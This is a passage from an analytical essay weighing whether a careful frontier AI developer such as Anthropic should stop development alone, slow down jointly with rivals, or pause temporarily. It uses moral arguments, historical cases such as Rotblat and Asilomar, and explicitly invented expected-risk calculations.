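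Plan C has a further problem if more than one company adopts it. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports Buterin's argument that each lab could regard the others' decisions as dangerous, which would lead to confrontation and an arms race. In Buterin's summary of the plan, the careful companies are supposed to pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. So unless a single careful company is ahead of everyone, Plan C needs a joint slowdown too. It would involve fewer parties than a global pause, but they would have to agree when racing was most tempting.

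### Taking part in something that might kill everyone

Häggström thinks it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants Amodei, who proposes slowing down, to stop the car instead.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, can have a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such research, but if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. If only the outcome matters, George should accept. Williams objected that this leaves out people's special responsibility for what they themselves do, beyond their responsibility for what others do.

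George has a better excuse than a frontier developer, because he can help by working slowly. A developer that wants a leader's influence has to build powerful AI about as fast as its least careful rival. Its precautions may reduce the danger, but its speed adds to it, and the replacement argument includes only the effect of the precautions.

Mowshowitz says that racing to superintelligence under present conditions looks "rather deontologically evil" to him, even though he isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results). He entirely rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He also rejects Alexander's comparison to using frontier AI, because paying for a chatbot has a tiny effect on the race, while building the next model has a large one. But he allows that a large enough benefit might justify taking part, provided those who do so admit that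 it is wrong.

Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. But in a race the risk also depends on the choices of OpenAI, Google and Chinese developers, which weakens his answer, and Amodei has spent the autumn saying that the industry is moving too fast.

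A duty not to take part also needs a threshold, since almost any new technology has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Nobody in the dispute has set one. But Evan Hubinger, who is in charge of making Anthropic's AI systems safe, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. In any other industry, most people would forbid a company to impose a risk that large on strangers, even if a competitor was about to impose a slightly larger one.

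### How much time would it buy?

Stopping might be worthwhile even if it only delayed the catastrophe, because people would live longer and have more time to prevent it. Each month of delay matters more if the catastrophe could come soon, as some forecasts made in November suggested. After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made an intelligence explosion in 2027 his baseline forecast, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6–12 months". A three-month delay would be a quarter to a half of that period. Mowshowitz thinks that many people moved their forecasts too far and should also be prepared for a fairly normal 2029.

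Both sides agree that racing uses up valuable time, and Mowshowitz says they should argue about how much time it uses up and how valuable that time is. One company may gain very little time by stopping alone. If Anthropic is a month ahead of OpenAI and stops for good, the first dangerous system arrives about a month later than it would have, when OpenAI builds it. The delay is longer only if other developers slow down as well, because they have less to copy or less reason to hurry.

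For the same reason, a small lead also weakens Plan C, the main alternative to stopping alone. A company one month ahead has only one month to make its AI safe before a rival catches up. Both options therefore look futile in a close race. Either would achieve much more with a year's lead, since the company could delay the first dangerous system by a year or spend the year on safety work.

### Would stopping persuade anyone?

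A lone stop could do far more good if it led to a joint one. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit major labs and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. The best recent example is Jacob Coxon, who had worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in early September and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Hubinger then agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone. Amodei's first pacing essay came out on 12 September, and Musk and Altman endorsed it.

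Coxon's resignation probably brought a decade-old debate into the public eye, as Hindustan Times says, but it may not have led three chief executives to call for a slowdown. The Hugging Face attack and the employees' statement had already come in July, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training in August. Amodei's essay relied heavily on the Hugging Face incident, and he could well have been planning it before Coxon left. The order of events doesn't show whether Coxon prompted the essay or only made people readier to listen to it.

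What followed was also much less than SURA calls for. As far as the public record shows, no company leader stopped anything because of Coxon, and Anthropic released another frontier model ten days after Amodei's essay. Hubinger made one of the most striking statements of the month without resigning, so raising awareness doesn't always require stopping. But he was responding to someone who had resigned, and he might otherwise have said nothing.

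According to *AI #195*, by 19 November Coxon had also pledged to donate his Anthropic equity. The pledge makes it harder to accuse him of talking up a company he partly owned. This news appeared two months after Amodei's essay, so it probably doesn't explain the reaction in September.

Coxon's case is better evidence about employees than about companies. To signal the danger by stopping, a frontier developer would have to give up billions in revenue and perhaps its existence, far more than any employee gives up by resigning. Stopping would also remove a competitor, and the remaining companies might hire its staff and take its customers. No leading AI company has stopped for good to persuade the others, so estimates of the effect are guesses.

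Stopping quietly is unlikely to persuade anyone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on an atomic bomb. He kept his reasons to himself, and his colleagues finished the American bomb the following summer. He later campaigned publicly against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work.

### A calculation

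The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. The following figures are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if all developers slow down together, 25% in a race that includes the careful developer, and 30% in a race without it. If the careful developer stays, there is a 10% chance of a joint slowdown. The total risk is then:

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 25% = 23%

If the developer stops, let q be the chance of a joint slowdown. The total risk is:

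q × 5% + (1 − q) × 30% = 30% − 25q%

The risk from stopping is below the 23% risk from staying only if q is more than 0.28, so stopping has to nearly triple the chance of a joint slowdown, from 10% to more than 28%. If stopping only doubled the chance, to 20%, the risk would be 25%, and the developer would have done better to stay.

The result depends heavily on how much safer the careful developer makes the race. In the next table, only the risk in a race without that developer changes.

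| Risk in a race without the careful developer | Chance of a joint slowdown needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|
| 22% | None; stopping is better even if the chance falls to zero |
| 25% | More than 10% |
| 27% | More than 18% |
| 30% | More than 28% |
| 35% | More than 40% |
| 40% | More than 49% |

In the top row, the careful developer speeds up the race so much that the world is safer without it, despite its precautions. In the second row, its presence doesn't change the danger, so stopping is worthwhile if it improves the chance of a joint slowdown at all. In the lower rows, the developer prevents so much harm by staying that stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a joint slowdown to about 50%.

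Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how likely a treaty is could still give opposite advice. Someone who trusts Anthropic's safety work and thinks OpenAI and xAI are reckless will be near the bottom of the table, while someone who thinks Anthropic mainly speeds up AI development will be near the top and may favour stopping without expecting any rival to follow.

They may also disagree about whether stopping makes a joint slowdown more likely. Alexander argues that SURA is bad even for Plan A, and Mowshowitz expects the opposite. For instance, a company that stops might lose its say when governments consult the industry. If stopping cut the chance of a joint slowdown from 10% to 5%, the risk in the original example would be 28.75%, nearly six percentage points higher than if the company stayed.

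The calculation leaves out time, so a catastrophe next year counts the same as one in 2035. It also leaves out any duty not to take part. If the careful developer stays and the race ends in disaster, it may have helped cause it, which has special weight in an argument like Williams's. A developer doing this calculation could also gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the answer. It can always justify staying by raising its estimate of the risk in a race without it by a few percentage points, so outsiders should be especially sceptical of a company's own estimate of that risk.

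### Between stopping for good and racing

Much of the dispute is about an extreme case. Irving calls Alexander's target a straw man and says Alexander admits this deep in the post. Mowshowitz thinks a fully executed SURA would harm Plan C, but that milder forms might well help it. A developer has at least three options short of stopping permanently.

A developer can slow down without falling behind its rivals, as Anthropic did with Mythos and may be doing again with its next model. This lets it keep its influence, but only a developer with a lead can do it. When OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within ten days, Anthropic had almost no lead left in released models. Anthropic may have had a larger lead in unreleased models, but its rivals may also have had better models they hadn't released.

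A developer can also stop capabilities research but continue to sell its existing products and study how to make AI safe. This answers much of the moral objection, since the company no longer builds more dangerous systems. It also keeps a team of safety researchers together. At first, those researchers would have some of the best models in the world to study, but a year later their models would be a year behind the frontier. By Amodei's own argument about the models of 2023, old models may not reveal the problems of new ones. The company would also run short of money as its models aged. It could ask rivals for access to their newest models, but it would have little to offer in return.

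The company would also have to separate safety research from capabilities research, which is hard when better training methods serve both. Irving's version makes this easier by letting the company define its own pause. It could stop only its frontier training runs, or its small capability experiments as well, and it could draw the line around existing teams and projects. A joint pause would need a definition that fitted every company involved. Irving wants the company to strengthen its definition later, as others join. But rivals would find a definition the company wrote for itself harder to check, and might not accept it as a reason to stop their own work.

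If the aim is a joint slowdown, stopping for a fixed term and inviting others to do the same has the best odds of the three options. If the careful developer stops for three months and resumes when nobody follows, it has fallen behind but is still in the race, so the risk from a race rises only from 25% to 26%. Stopping is then better than staying if it raises the chance of a joint slowdown from 10% to just over 14%. At a 20% chance, the temporary stop gives an overall risk of 21.8%, compared with 23% for staying and 25% for stopping for good. A permanent stop might be more persuasive because the developer gives up more, but on these figures it would have to be twice as persuasive to be worth doing.

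Biologists once paused potentially dangerous research without waiting for everyone else to agree. In July 1974, a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg announced that they would put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and asked colleagues around the world to join them. Researchers held back until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February. Stopping was easier for the biologists than it would be for AI developers, because they had little money at stake, a few public agencies paid for most of the work, and a delay of several months was unlikely to ruin anyone. But they also had no treaty or inspectors to rely on.

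The calculation ignores the harm a failed invitation would do. If Anthropic stopped for three months and OpenAI, Google and xAI all carried on, everyone would have evidence that rivals don't follow, and the next company to consider a pause would find it harder to justify. Anthropic could reduce this danger by asking for a delay short enough that a rival might match it. Its current pretraining delay is about the right length, but Amodei did not make extending it conditional on what OpenAI or Google did. To turn it into an invitation, he would have to say how much longer Anthropic would wait if they waited too.
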